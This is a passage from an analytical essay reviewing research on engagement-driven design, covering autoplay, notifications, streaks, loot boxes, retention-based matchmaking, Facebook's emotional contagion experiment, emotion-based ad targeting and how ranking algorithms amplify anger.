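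The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is not. Twenty-one minutes is about two-fifths of participants' usual viewing time. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that about two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender raised the number of days on which people watched anything by only 0.21%. Days and minutes are different measures, but the gap is still large. With 38 people in a group, one person who watches three extra hours a day raises the average by nearly five minutes. The statistical test compared each group with its own past, which doesn't fully account for chance in who was assigned to which group.

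The records also include everything Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and autoplay would have kept going while they slept. Some of the missing minutes may therefore be from episodes that nobody was watching.

The result applies most directly to services like YouTube, which added a similar "Up Next" feature in 2015. On TikTok, people have to swipe to get another video, so they make at least a small choice each time.

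### Why fewer notifications can bring people back

A notification can interrupt people who aren't using the app. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why a short-sighted system at Twitter would send every notification it could, because sending one always creates some chance that the user will open it.

Sending a dull notification now can make a user less likely to open a better one later. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of opening a dull notification today and a 30% chance of opening a more interesting one tomorrow. If ignoring the first lowers tomorrow's chance to 27%, sending both produces about 0.29 opens on average, and sending only the second produces 0.30. A system that counts only immediate opens sends both, because a 2% chance of an open today is better than zero.

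O'Brien and colleagues used past records to estimate how a run of opened or ignored notifications affects the response to the next one. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise the number of notifications users opened over the following days. In a live test, the new system sent fewer notifications than Twitter's existing one and people opened a larger share of them, while overall engagement stayed the same. Optimising over a longer period can therefore make software less intrusive, although in the simulated feeds described earlier it made manipulation an effective strategy.

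Other operators have had similar results. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had cut its notifications substantially, with no drop in engagement, by concentrating on those most likely to change what a user did. A post by Meta analysts, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describes a year-long test in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but by the end of the year they were using it more than people with the usual number. A one-month test would have suggested that more notifications were better. The companies chose which results to publish, so they may have left out less flattering ones.

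Independent researchers have tested the effects of delivering all of a phone's notifications less often or not at all. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people in India to one of four notification arrangements for two weeks.

| Delivery | Average phone unlocks |
|---|---|
| As usual | 57 |
| In a batch every hour | 50 |
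| In three batches a day | 37 |
| None | 46 |

Only the group that got notifications in three batches differed reliably from the group that got them as usual. Its members also reported less stress and better concentration, but worried more about missing something. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those who got them as usual.

Fitz and colleagues compare notifications to slot machines and attribute part of the appeal of notifications to their unpredictable timing. The study's results give this little support, because hourly batches hardly helped, even though they are as predictable as batches three times a day. Longer gaps between notifications seem a better explanation for the benefit of three batches a day. The study also had no reliable data on how long people used their phones, and about a third of the people who started it didn't finish.

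*Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a trial with 205 participants, did measure screen time. Turning notifications off for a week changed neither screen time nor how often participants checked their phones, but it increased their fear of missing out. Notifications clearly interrupt people, but neither trial shows that they add to the total time people spend on their phones.

### Streaks, appointments and counters

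Many games reward players for coming back at set times. *Mind the Dark* (2025), a study of manipulative design aimed at children, describes "play by appointment", in which the game decides when people can play, and gives *Animal Crossing* and *Pokémon Go* as examples. The photo app BeReal similarly prompts people once a day at an unpredictable time and gives them two minutes to post.

Streaks give users a record that they must return every day to keep. Snapchat shows two friends how many days in a row they have sent each other pictures, and the count disappears if either misses a day. Someone with a 200-day streak may send a picture of the ceiling just to keep it going. Part of the pressure is that the friend would lose the streak too.

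The best evidence on streaks comes from seven studies by the marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch. People were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. This is good evidence that the display matters. A streak can also backfire on the operator, because someone who loses one has less reason to return. We can't infer from either effect how long people stay once they have opened the app, since keeping a streak going may take only a few seconds, for example by sending a picture of a ceiling.

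Pull-to-refresh, in which people drag a feed downwards to load new posts, reminds many critics of a slot machine's lever. The software designer Loren Brichter introduced it in Tweetie, an early Twitter app. The resemblance is little evidence that the gesture keeps people using a feed. If infinite scroll keeps them there by removing actions, pull-to-refresh should make them more likely to leave, because it adds one. Nobody seems to have published a test of how removing it changes people's use of a feed.

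Counters such as likes and follower numbers work like a game's score. Instagram's trial of hidden like counts should have been an ideal test, but the company did not publish whether it affected time spent. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* quoted an internal slide according to which the trial had not changed overall measures of well-being. Hiding the count does not remove the likes, and the experiments on posting suggest that people respond to the likes themselves.

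### Loot boxes

A loot box is a package in a video game that players buy with real money without knowing what is inside. Its contents may be rare or worthless. Loot boxes resemble gambling much more closely than feeds do, because players pay for each attempt.

People with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018) found a strong link in a large survey, but the participants had chosen to take part in a study of loot boxes. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who didn't know what the study was about. The link remained, though gambling problems accounted for only about 5% of the variation in spending. In *Adolescents and loot boxes*, a survey of older teenagers, the figure was 12%.

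The direction of the link is disputed. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, people who already gamble too much might find loot boxes especially tempting, or something else might cause both. *Loot box engagement*, a review of the research, found that every study it included had questioned people only once, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

A better test came when the developer of *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that problem gamblers then spent significantly less on the game. If they simply overspent on games in general, they should have kept buying other things. The finding is fragile, because in one analysis it lost statistical significance after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. It also doesn't show whether loot boxes had caused anyone's gambling problem.

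None of this transfers easily to feeds. A swipe may bring a good or a bad post, like opening a box, but it costs no money and users can't bet more to recover a loss.

### Choosing opponents so that players don't quit

Online games usually match players of similar skill. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing opponents to keep as many people playing as possible instead. The researchers, several of whom worked at the games company Electronic Arts (EA), had noticed that players' recent results predicted whether they would stop playing for at least a week.

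| Last three matches, newest last | Players who then stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

The method has three steps. A skill model estimates how likely each player is to win, lose or draw against every other player waiting. A second model estimates each player's risk of quitting after each of those results, using their last ten matches and how often they have played lately. Every possible pair then gets a score:

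pair's risk = sum over results of (probability of the result × the two players' combined risk of quitting after it)

Finally, an algorithm divides everyone into pairs so that the total risk is as low as possible.

Suppose four people are waiting. One strong player has just lost twice, while another strong player and two weak ones have each won twice. A strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time, players of equal skill each win half their matches, and there are no draws. If the system matches people by skill, the table's figures give a total risk of 16.8 percentage points. If it pairs the strong player who has been losing with a weak one, the total falls to 16.44. The system therefore arranges a probable win for the player who has been losing, because another loss would add more to that player's risk than a loss would add to the weak opponent's.

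Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation built from 36.9 million matches in an EA game. In each round they counted how many players would play again within eight hours. Their method kept 0.3% to 1.1% more players than matching by skill in pools of 200 to 500, but fewer in pools of 100. In the largest pool, even the worst possible pairing, which they included as a check, kept only about 1% fewer players than the best.

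They calculate that an average gain of 0.7% a round would grow to 15% over 20 rounds. But only about 52% of the simulated players stayed after each round. At that rate, about two in a million would still be playing after 20 rounds, and a 15% increase would add less than one player per million. Keen players would last longer than average, though the calculation doesn't account for this.

A more basic weakness is that the simulation used the same model of quitting to choose opponents and to decide who quit, so only chance could have made the method do badly. In real life, people who lose three times in a row may stop because they are tired, and tiredness may also be why they lost. If so, an easy opponent wouldn't remove their reason for stopping. The paper reports no test on live players.

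This is still the closest published parallel to a feed that rations satisfaction. A ranker could predict when someone is about to close the app and save a good post for that moment. But game designers have a reason to ration wins, because one player's win is another's loss, whereas a ranker can show good posts to everyone. Secrecy also matters more in a game. A player who learned that the software had arranged an easy win would probably enjoy it less, so the method fits the definition of manipulation better than most feed features do.

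### The Hooked model

The design writer Nir Eyal combined several of these techniques into a method for developers. His book *Hooked* (2014) describes a loop with four steps: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment. On a social media app, the trigger might be a notification and the action might be opening the app. The variable reward is the mixture of good and dull posts. The user then invests something, such as a photo or a new contact, which the app can follow up with another notification. Eyal argues that after enough rounds, boredom or loneliness becomes the trigger, and the user opens the app without a notification.

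The model is good evidence of how some designers think, but it isn't an experimental result. The trials of notifications offer little support for its first step. Eyal's site, Nir and Far, did present some data on the result of the loop. *The Link Between Habits and User Satisfaction* (2014) reports a survey of social apps in which Facebook ranked first for both frequency of use and satisfaction. This might mean that habits make people happy with a product, but people also use products more often because they like them.

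In *Hooked*, Eyal answers the charge that this is manipulation by telling designers to ask whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves people's lives. That leaves the judgement to people who profit from a favourable answer. He later argued in *Indistractable* (2019) that distraction usually begins with a feeling people want to escape, and that most adults can regain control by planning their time and changing their settings.

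The Netflix experiment partly supports him. About half of the participants who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and only a third planned to leave it off. But before the experiment, 62% of participants had said they didn't like videos to start by themselves, although all of them had autoplay on. Netflix let people change the setting only on its website, and 92% of participants usually watched on a television.

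## Can a feed change what people feel?

Experiments have shown that a feed can make people angrier or sadder for a short time. It is less certain that moods spread between users through a feed, which is called emotional contagion. That claim caused an outcry in 2014. Psychologists had already observed contagion in laboratories between people in direct contact, and Facebook's researchers wanted to know whether it also happens when people only read each other's posts.

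### One week in January 2012

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, report an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people from 11 to 18 January 2012. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

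Facebook ran two experiments in parallel, one holding back some of the positive posts by users' friends and the other holding back some of the negative ones. Each time a user opened the feed, the software left out each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90% that depended on the user's ID number. The post might still appear the next time, and the user could find it on the friend's page.

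Each experiment had its own control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts chosen at random. The appropriate control for a user who lost 10% of positive posts was a user who lost 4.68% of all posts. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in all participants' own status updates, which totalled more than 122 million words.

| Posts held back | Positive words per 10,000 | Negative words per 10,000 |
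|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 fewer | 4 more |
| Negative | 6 more | 7 fewer |

Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later said the result amounted to one fewer emotional word per thousand, according to Pew Research Center's *Facebook’s experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014). About 620,000 of the participants posted that week, writing about 200 words each. At that rate, the average user would leave out one positive word every five weeks.

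### Mood, manners or imitation?

People can change what they write without feeling any differently. In *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni imagines someone who opens Facebook to post about an "awesome day" at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has just died. The user may then decide not to post out of tact rather than sadness. With effects this small, a few such decisions could account for the whole result.

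People might also copy the tone of what they read. Kramer and colleagues replied that imitation alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. But Galen Panger, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out that removing one emotion from a feed usually increases the other's share. If Facebook held back half of the positive posts in a user's feed, about 23 of every 100 posts would disappear, and negative posts would rise from 22% to 29% of the feed. In the control group, which lost posts at random, the share would stay at 22%. The user would therefore have proportionally more negative posts to imitate.

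This objection assumes that few posts contained both positive and negative words. If many did, holding back positive posts would have removed negative words too. The two effects would cancel out if 10.5% of all posts contained both. Kramer told Panger that he didn't know the actual figure.

A more serious problem is that counting words may be a poor way to measure mood. Kramer and colleagues cited research in which such counts matched people's own reports of well-being. But *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) used four studies that asked young adults how they felt at various times of day, and found that their answers and the emotional words in their Facebook posts did not predict each other. When the researchers simulated much larger samples, significant links appeared, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong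 direction. Ratings by human judges who read the same posts did consistently predict how the writers felt.

In *Emotion in Social Media*, Panger (2017) studied 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users. People's own ratings of the emotions in their posts had a low to moderate correlation with how they felt during the week. The correlation disappeared when the word-counting program that Facebook had used rated the posts instead.

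The random assignment still shows that Facebook's changes to the feed altered what people wrote. But the paper's abstract also claims that contagion leads people "to experience the same emotions without their awareness", and the researchers measured neither experience nor awareness. The title's "massive-scale" is also accurate only for the sample, not the effect. Kramer apologised for how the paper had described the research.

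### Does a tiny effect matter?

The largest effects in the experiment were 0.02 standard deviations. Yarkoni compares this to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. Researchers can detect such a difference in a sample of hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody would notice it in a friend.

Kramer and colleagues argued that even a small effect should be taken seriously, because the change to the feed was slight and many other things influence people's moods. This seems right. An operator that chose posts for their emotional force, rather than dropping some because of a single word, could well have a larger effect, but we can't tell from the experiment how much larger.

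Their other reason was scale. They calculated that in early 2013 even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. This total is a poor measure of harm, because harm depends on how the changes are distributed. Positive words made up about 5% of what the average participant wrote. An average loss of one word per thousand could mean that everyone became imperceptibly less cheerful, or that one person in fifty stopped using positive words altogether. The published averages can't rule out the second possibility, which would be alarming.

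### The dispute over consent

Facebook didn't ask the participants whether they wanted to take part. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. The ethics board at Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

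The journal's editor-in-chief responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He noted that the journal expects researchers to follow the Common Rule, the American policy on research with human subjects, but that the rule did not bind Facebook as a private company. The editors had therefore considered it appropriate to publish the paper. He nevertheless called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

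Yarkoni defended the experiment and thought many ethics boards would have waived consent for it. Boards can do so when a study carries minimal risk, doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare and would be impracticable without the waiver, provided that participants get more information afterwards where appropriate. He also argued that large websites constantly test changes on their users, mostly to raise revenue, and that punishing a company for publishing one such test would only encourage secrecy.

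The comparison with commercial testing shows that the experiment was ordinary, but not that users had accepted such experiments. Yarkoni had assumed that most people knew about them, but admitted after reading the reactions that he had been wrong. An outside review before the experiment would also have been useful, whatever the reviewers decided about consent. They might have asked, for instance, whether to exclude people with depression.

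Others shared Yarkoni's worry about secrecy. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* describes a group of ethicists who warned that the attacks could discourage research. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports the suspicion that companies continued such experiments but stopped talking about them. It adds that the dispute may have helped bring about an ethical review process at Facebook.

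### Gloomy friends and lost matches

Contagion is hard to identify without an experiment. If two friends both post gloomily on the same day, one may have affected the other. But gloomy people may also choose gloomy friends, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Or both friends may be reacting to the same event, such as a loss by the football team they support.

In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) studied the tweets of 3,800 Twitter users during a week in September 2014. For each tweet, they reconstructed the user's incoming tweets, meaning those posted in the previous hour by accounts the user followed. As a baseline, they sampled at random from all users' incoming tweets. Before users posted something negative, 21.6% of their incoming tweets had been negative, compared with 17.3% in the baseline. Before they posted something positive, 38.9% had been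 positive, compared with 34.4% in the baseline.

Homophily alone could produce differences of this size. Suppose half of all users are gloomy. They tweet negatively 40% of the time and follow accounts that do so 30% of the time. The cheerful half tweet negatively 10% of the time and follow accounts that do so 15% of the time. Everyone tweets equally often, and nobody affects anyone else. The pooled baseline is then 22.5% negative, but the feed before a negative tweet averages 27% negative, because gloomy users wrote most of the negative tweets.

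Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that an observational study like theirs can't separate contagion from homophily. Comparing the tweets each person received only with those the same person received at other times would remove the effect of stable differences between users, but not the effect of a shared event such as a lost match, which upsets the user and the people they follow within the same hour.

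### Rain in another city

Random assignment solves both problems, and rain can sometimes substitute for it. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) studied the posts of Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities over 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. Kramer was also one of the researchers. On rainy days, people wrote 1.19% fewer positive posts and 1.16% more negative ones. The researchers then checked whether the posts of these people's friends also changed in cities where it wasn't raining.

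In simplified form, their model is

emotion in a city = the city's usual level + the day's usual level + β × local rain + γ × friends' emotion + chance

The city's usual level accounts for places whose residents are always more cheerful than others, and the day's usual level accounts for holidays and national news. The effect of contagion is γ. Friends affect each other in both directions, so the researchers couldn't estimate γ by simply comparing them and used only the part of the friends' emotion that rain predicted. Friends' moods don't cause rain, and rain doesn't change their personalities. To keep local weather out of the comparison, they used only days when the city itself was dry.

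Coviello and colleagues found that if rain leads people in one city to write 100 fewer positive posts, their friends in dry cities write 175 fewer, a ratio of 1.75. For negative posts, the ratio was 1.29. Each extra positive post also reduced friends' negative posts by 1.80. These figures are totals across all of a person's friends, which makes them sound far larger than the effects in the Facebook experiment. For someone with 200 friends, 1.75 extra posts is less than one per hundred friends.

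The researchers also found that tomorrow's rain did not affect friends' posts today. An effect would have meant that something was wrong with the method. Adjusting for the number of posts about the weather made little difference to the results, so friends were not just discussing the rain.

The method still assumes that rain affects distant friends only through people's emotional posts. Someone stuck indoors might phone a friend to complain, or cancel a visit, and change the friend's mood without the feed. The study also relied on counting emotional words. It is good evidence that emotional expression spreads between friends, but weaker evidence that it spreads through Facebook or that anyone's feelings changed.

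### Asking people how they feel

Researchers can avoid the problems of word counts by asking people about their mood while they use the feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A browser extension moved hostile political posts down some people's feeds and added such posts to other people's feeds, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants answered short questions placed among the posts, rating how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt from 0 to 100.

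| Change to the feed | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.1 points | −3.7 points |
| More hostile posts | +5.1 points | +4.4 points |

Calm and excitement didn't change significantly. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant difference, so the effects were probably brief.

This is much better evidence that a feed can change how people feel than the 2012 experiment was. It isn't necessarily evidence of contagion, though. A post about the other party's latest outrage may anger readers because of what the party did, rather than because they catch the author's anger.

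The participants had agreed to take part, and 74% said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. This weakens the argument that it is impractical to get consent for experiments on feeds. But reliably detecting an effect as small as the one Facebook found would take nearly 40,000 people in each group, far more than researchers outside a platform usually recruit.

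Effects on mood over months are harder to find. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave people one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Among 9,386 participants, the new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of two rankings that added posts from accounts they didn't follow. The rankings ran through a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which may have hidden a real effect.

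Outside experiments, browsing seems fairly calm. Panger asked people about their emotions throughout a week and found that they were mostly winding down when they browsed Facebook or Twitter, though their feelings were slightly more negative. They felt slightly more envy than usual while browsing Facebook and less than usual while browsing Twitter. The emotions most overrepresented in posts were generally not the ones people felt while browsing, which counts against strong contagion. But Panger compared typical posts with typical moods and did not match what each person saw to how they then felt, so he could have missed contagion in someone whose feed was unusually sad.

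*The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) followed people for two months after they first used a news feed, and compared them with similar people who hadn't. The language of depression, anxiety and stress in their posts increased sharply at first, then declined and levelled off. Choosing similar people makes the comparison fairer, but a worrying event could have both led someone to the news feed and made their posts more anxious. The study also inferred distress from language, so it can't show whether people felt worse.

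### Would a change of mood pay?

Optimising a feed for engagement rewards changing people's moods only if the new mood makes them more active. According to Yarkoni, Kramer gave two motives for the 2012 experiment. Facebook wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' good news makes people feel left out, and it feared that friends' negativity "might lead people to avoid visiting Facebook". If negativity does keep people away, an operator would lose money when its users are miserable.

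The experiment gives some support to this. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Both kinds of emotional post therefore seem to encourage people to write, positive ones more so. It is puzzling that the smaller drop was more statistically significant, since the groups were about the same size. The paper doesn't report how long people spent on Facebook, which matters more for selling advertisements than how much they wrote.

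Piccardi and colleagues measured time spent, posts, likes and shares. None changed significantly, although anger and sadness did. The study was too small to rule out modest effects, but it gives an operator little reason to think that making people angry or sad for a few minutes would be profitable.

*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) tests the link more directly by altering the images in a feed. The experiment found changes both in people's emotions and in when they stopped looking. However, participants rated their emotions only once, for the whole feed, after they had finished. The editing may also have changed how interesting the images were, so the change in mood may not have caused the change in when people stopped. Everyone saw the same prepared images instead of posts from friends, and the only alternative activity was another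 feed.

### Selling to unhappy teenagers

An operator could also profit from moods it hasn't caused, by showing people advertisements when they are most likely to buy. In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a confidential document by two Facebook executives in Australia, the same leak that Brown cites. According to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017), the document described how monitoring posts, comments and interactions could help identify when people felt "overwhelmed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure".

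According to Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens*, Facebook admitted that the document existed but rejected the newspaper's interpretation. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook said it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. Facebook also acknowledged that the research had bypassed its review process.

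The accusation returned in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified before a US Senate committee. MediaCat's *Is it unethical to target people based on their emotions?* reports that she told senators the company had told advertisers when 13- to 17-year-olds were feeling depressed, as a good time to show them an advertisement. She also mentioned girls who had just deleted a selfie.

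Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality" and pointed to the 2017 statement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*. At the hearing, senators also saw an internal chat in which a policy director asked whether Facebook was researching young mothers and their emotional state, and a colleague answered "yes". Senator Chuck Grassley later raised the targeting of teenagers in a letter to Meta.

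The document and the chat are good evidence that Facebook studied people's emotional states. The claim that it passed information about teenagers' moods to advertisers as a cue to sell rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's testimony, which Meta disputes. The public record also doesn't show whether such advertisements sold more. When Wynn-Williams said that people who feel bad about themselves are more likely to buy, she was describing what advertisers believe, not the results of a test.

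A platform could plausibly detect such moods. Simple word counts would probably fail, but the human judges in the study by Kross and colleagues could tell something about how people felt from their posts. A platform also has information the judges lacked, such as deleted photos and the time of night.

Even if Facebook's denial is true, its software could target sad people without giving advertisers a tool to do so or labelling anything as an emotion. As in the personality-targeting campaigns, the software picks out the people in an advertiser's audience who are most likely to respond. If people who have just deleted a selfie click more often on advertisements for make-up, and the software has access to data about the deletions, it could learn to show them more of these advertisements. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without records of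 what data the software had about people when it chose their advertisements.

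## Why do feeds show so much anger and hostility?

Feeds show so much anger for three reasons, and each makes the others worse. People react to bad news and political attacks, ranking algorithms amplify whatever gets reactions, and authors learn to post more of both. An operator controls only the ranking, so how much it can reduce the anger depends on how much each cause contributes. If hostility makes money, the operator also has little reason to change the ranking formula.

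### What people click on and what they share

The best evidence on attention comes from Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

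The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 showings. That gain is useful to a large website, but it shows only a small preference for negative headlines. The estimate also doesn't fully isolate the effect of negative words, because the editors changed more than one word at a time. For example, a headline about a "fake" agency and "ridiculous" attitudes to immigrants had a click rate of 0.65%, while another for the same story, about "favorite" superheroes, had 0.41%, but the two headlines also differed in almost every other way.

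The result for angry words in these experiments was inconclusive, while sad words increased clicks and fearful and moral words reduced them. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private, whereas sharing shows other people your views. Anger may therefore increase sharing more than clicking.

Studies of sharing find larger effects. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other political side, such as "Democrat" in a post by a conservative outlet, was associated with about 67% more shares, compared with 14% for each negative emotional word. Words about the poster's own side made no significant difference. Posts about opponents also got many more "angry" and laughing reactions.

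Rathje and colleagues counted mentions of opponents, though, and a mention need not be hostile. One of the most shared posts in their data announced that President Trump had been impeached. The number of shares also depends on how many people saw a post, which depends on the platform's ranking software. If Facebook's software showed posts about opponents to twice as many people, those posts would get more shares even if readers were no more inclined to share them. Upworthy's experiments avoid this problem because they measured clicks per showing.

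The appeal of hostility also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at posts by partisan accounts after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, both in July 2024. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became much more important just after each event.

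### Twitter's ranking against two alternatives

To find out what the ranker adds, researchers need to compare its choices with what the same person would have seen without it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

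The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Measure | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
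| Author's hostility to the reader's opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because operators test rankers for how well they retain users, and contented users should come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

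The last two rows matter most for the charge of manipulation. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when their feed was ranked rather than chronological. Yet the study's participants only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This makes it hard to defend an angry feed as merely giving people what they want, at least if "want" means what they say when asked.

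The ranked feed in this comparison also included tweets from strangers, so some of the additional anger may have come from them rather than from how Twitter ordered tweets from accounts the user followed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in the posts.

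People mostly followed accounts that shared their values (the average correlation was 0.30). But the posts X promoted from those accounts tended to express values the users cared less about (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the posts X promoted slightly matched Republicans' values.

Replies may explain the mismatch. Participants liked and reposted things that agreed with their values, but their replies had almost no relation to their values, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. People often reply to argue, and X's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues had usable reactions from only 149 people, so they offer this as a theory for others to test. X later reduced the weight it gave replies, which made a test possible, because the mismatch should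 then have shrunk if replies were the cause.

### What happens when users choose

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had judged as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and readers felt happier.

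But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat's feed would lose Republicans' insults to Democrats and keep Democrats' insults to Republicans. It would also contain fewer posts of any kind by Republicans.

This result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Half of them came from the engagement ranking, which probably left few polite posts by opponents to choose from. The researchers also tried a variant that put the less hostile tweet first whenever a user rated two tweets equally. This variant greatly reduced hostility to opponents without giving the reader more posts from their own side. With only three possible scores, many tweets must have tied, so the rule would have determined much of the ranking.

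Few users fill in surveys, so a working version would need another way to learn what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people type a request, such as one for respectful posts from a different perspective. A language model estimates how well each item fits the request, and the ranker adds that estimate to its usual score. In a trial, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd were more satisfied with the recommendations and engaged with them as much as before. Films are less divisive than politics, so the trial gives little evidence about whether users would ask for a calmer political feed.

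### Facebook's points system

Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how Facebook came to reward anger. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranker counted an emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the reasoning was that people who took the extra step of choosing an emoji felt more strongly about the post.

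In January 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points from an internal note. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without comment earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the users were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. Before that adjustment, four substantial comments were worth more than 100 likes, whether they contained congratulations or insults.

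Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the change by citing research that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes documents that add a commercial motive. Comments, likes and shares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

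The two motives are compatible, and Facebook did some research on both. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also gave some posts extra likes or comments and measured how much more their authors then posted, much as Twitter did with its boost. But as Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz, the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts and comments.

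By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Facebook usually halved the score of a bad post, but some posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after the cut. The company lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable".

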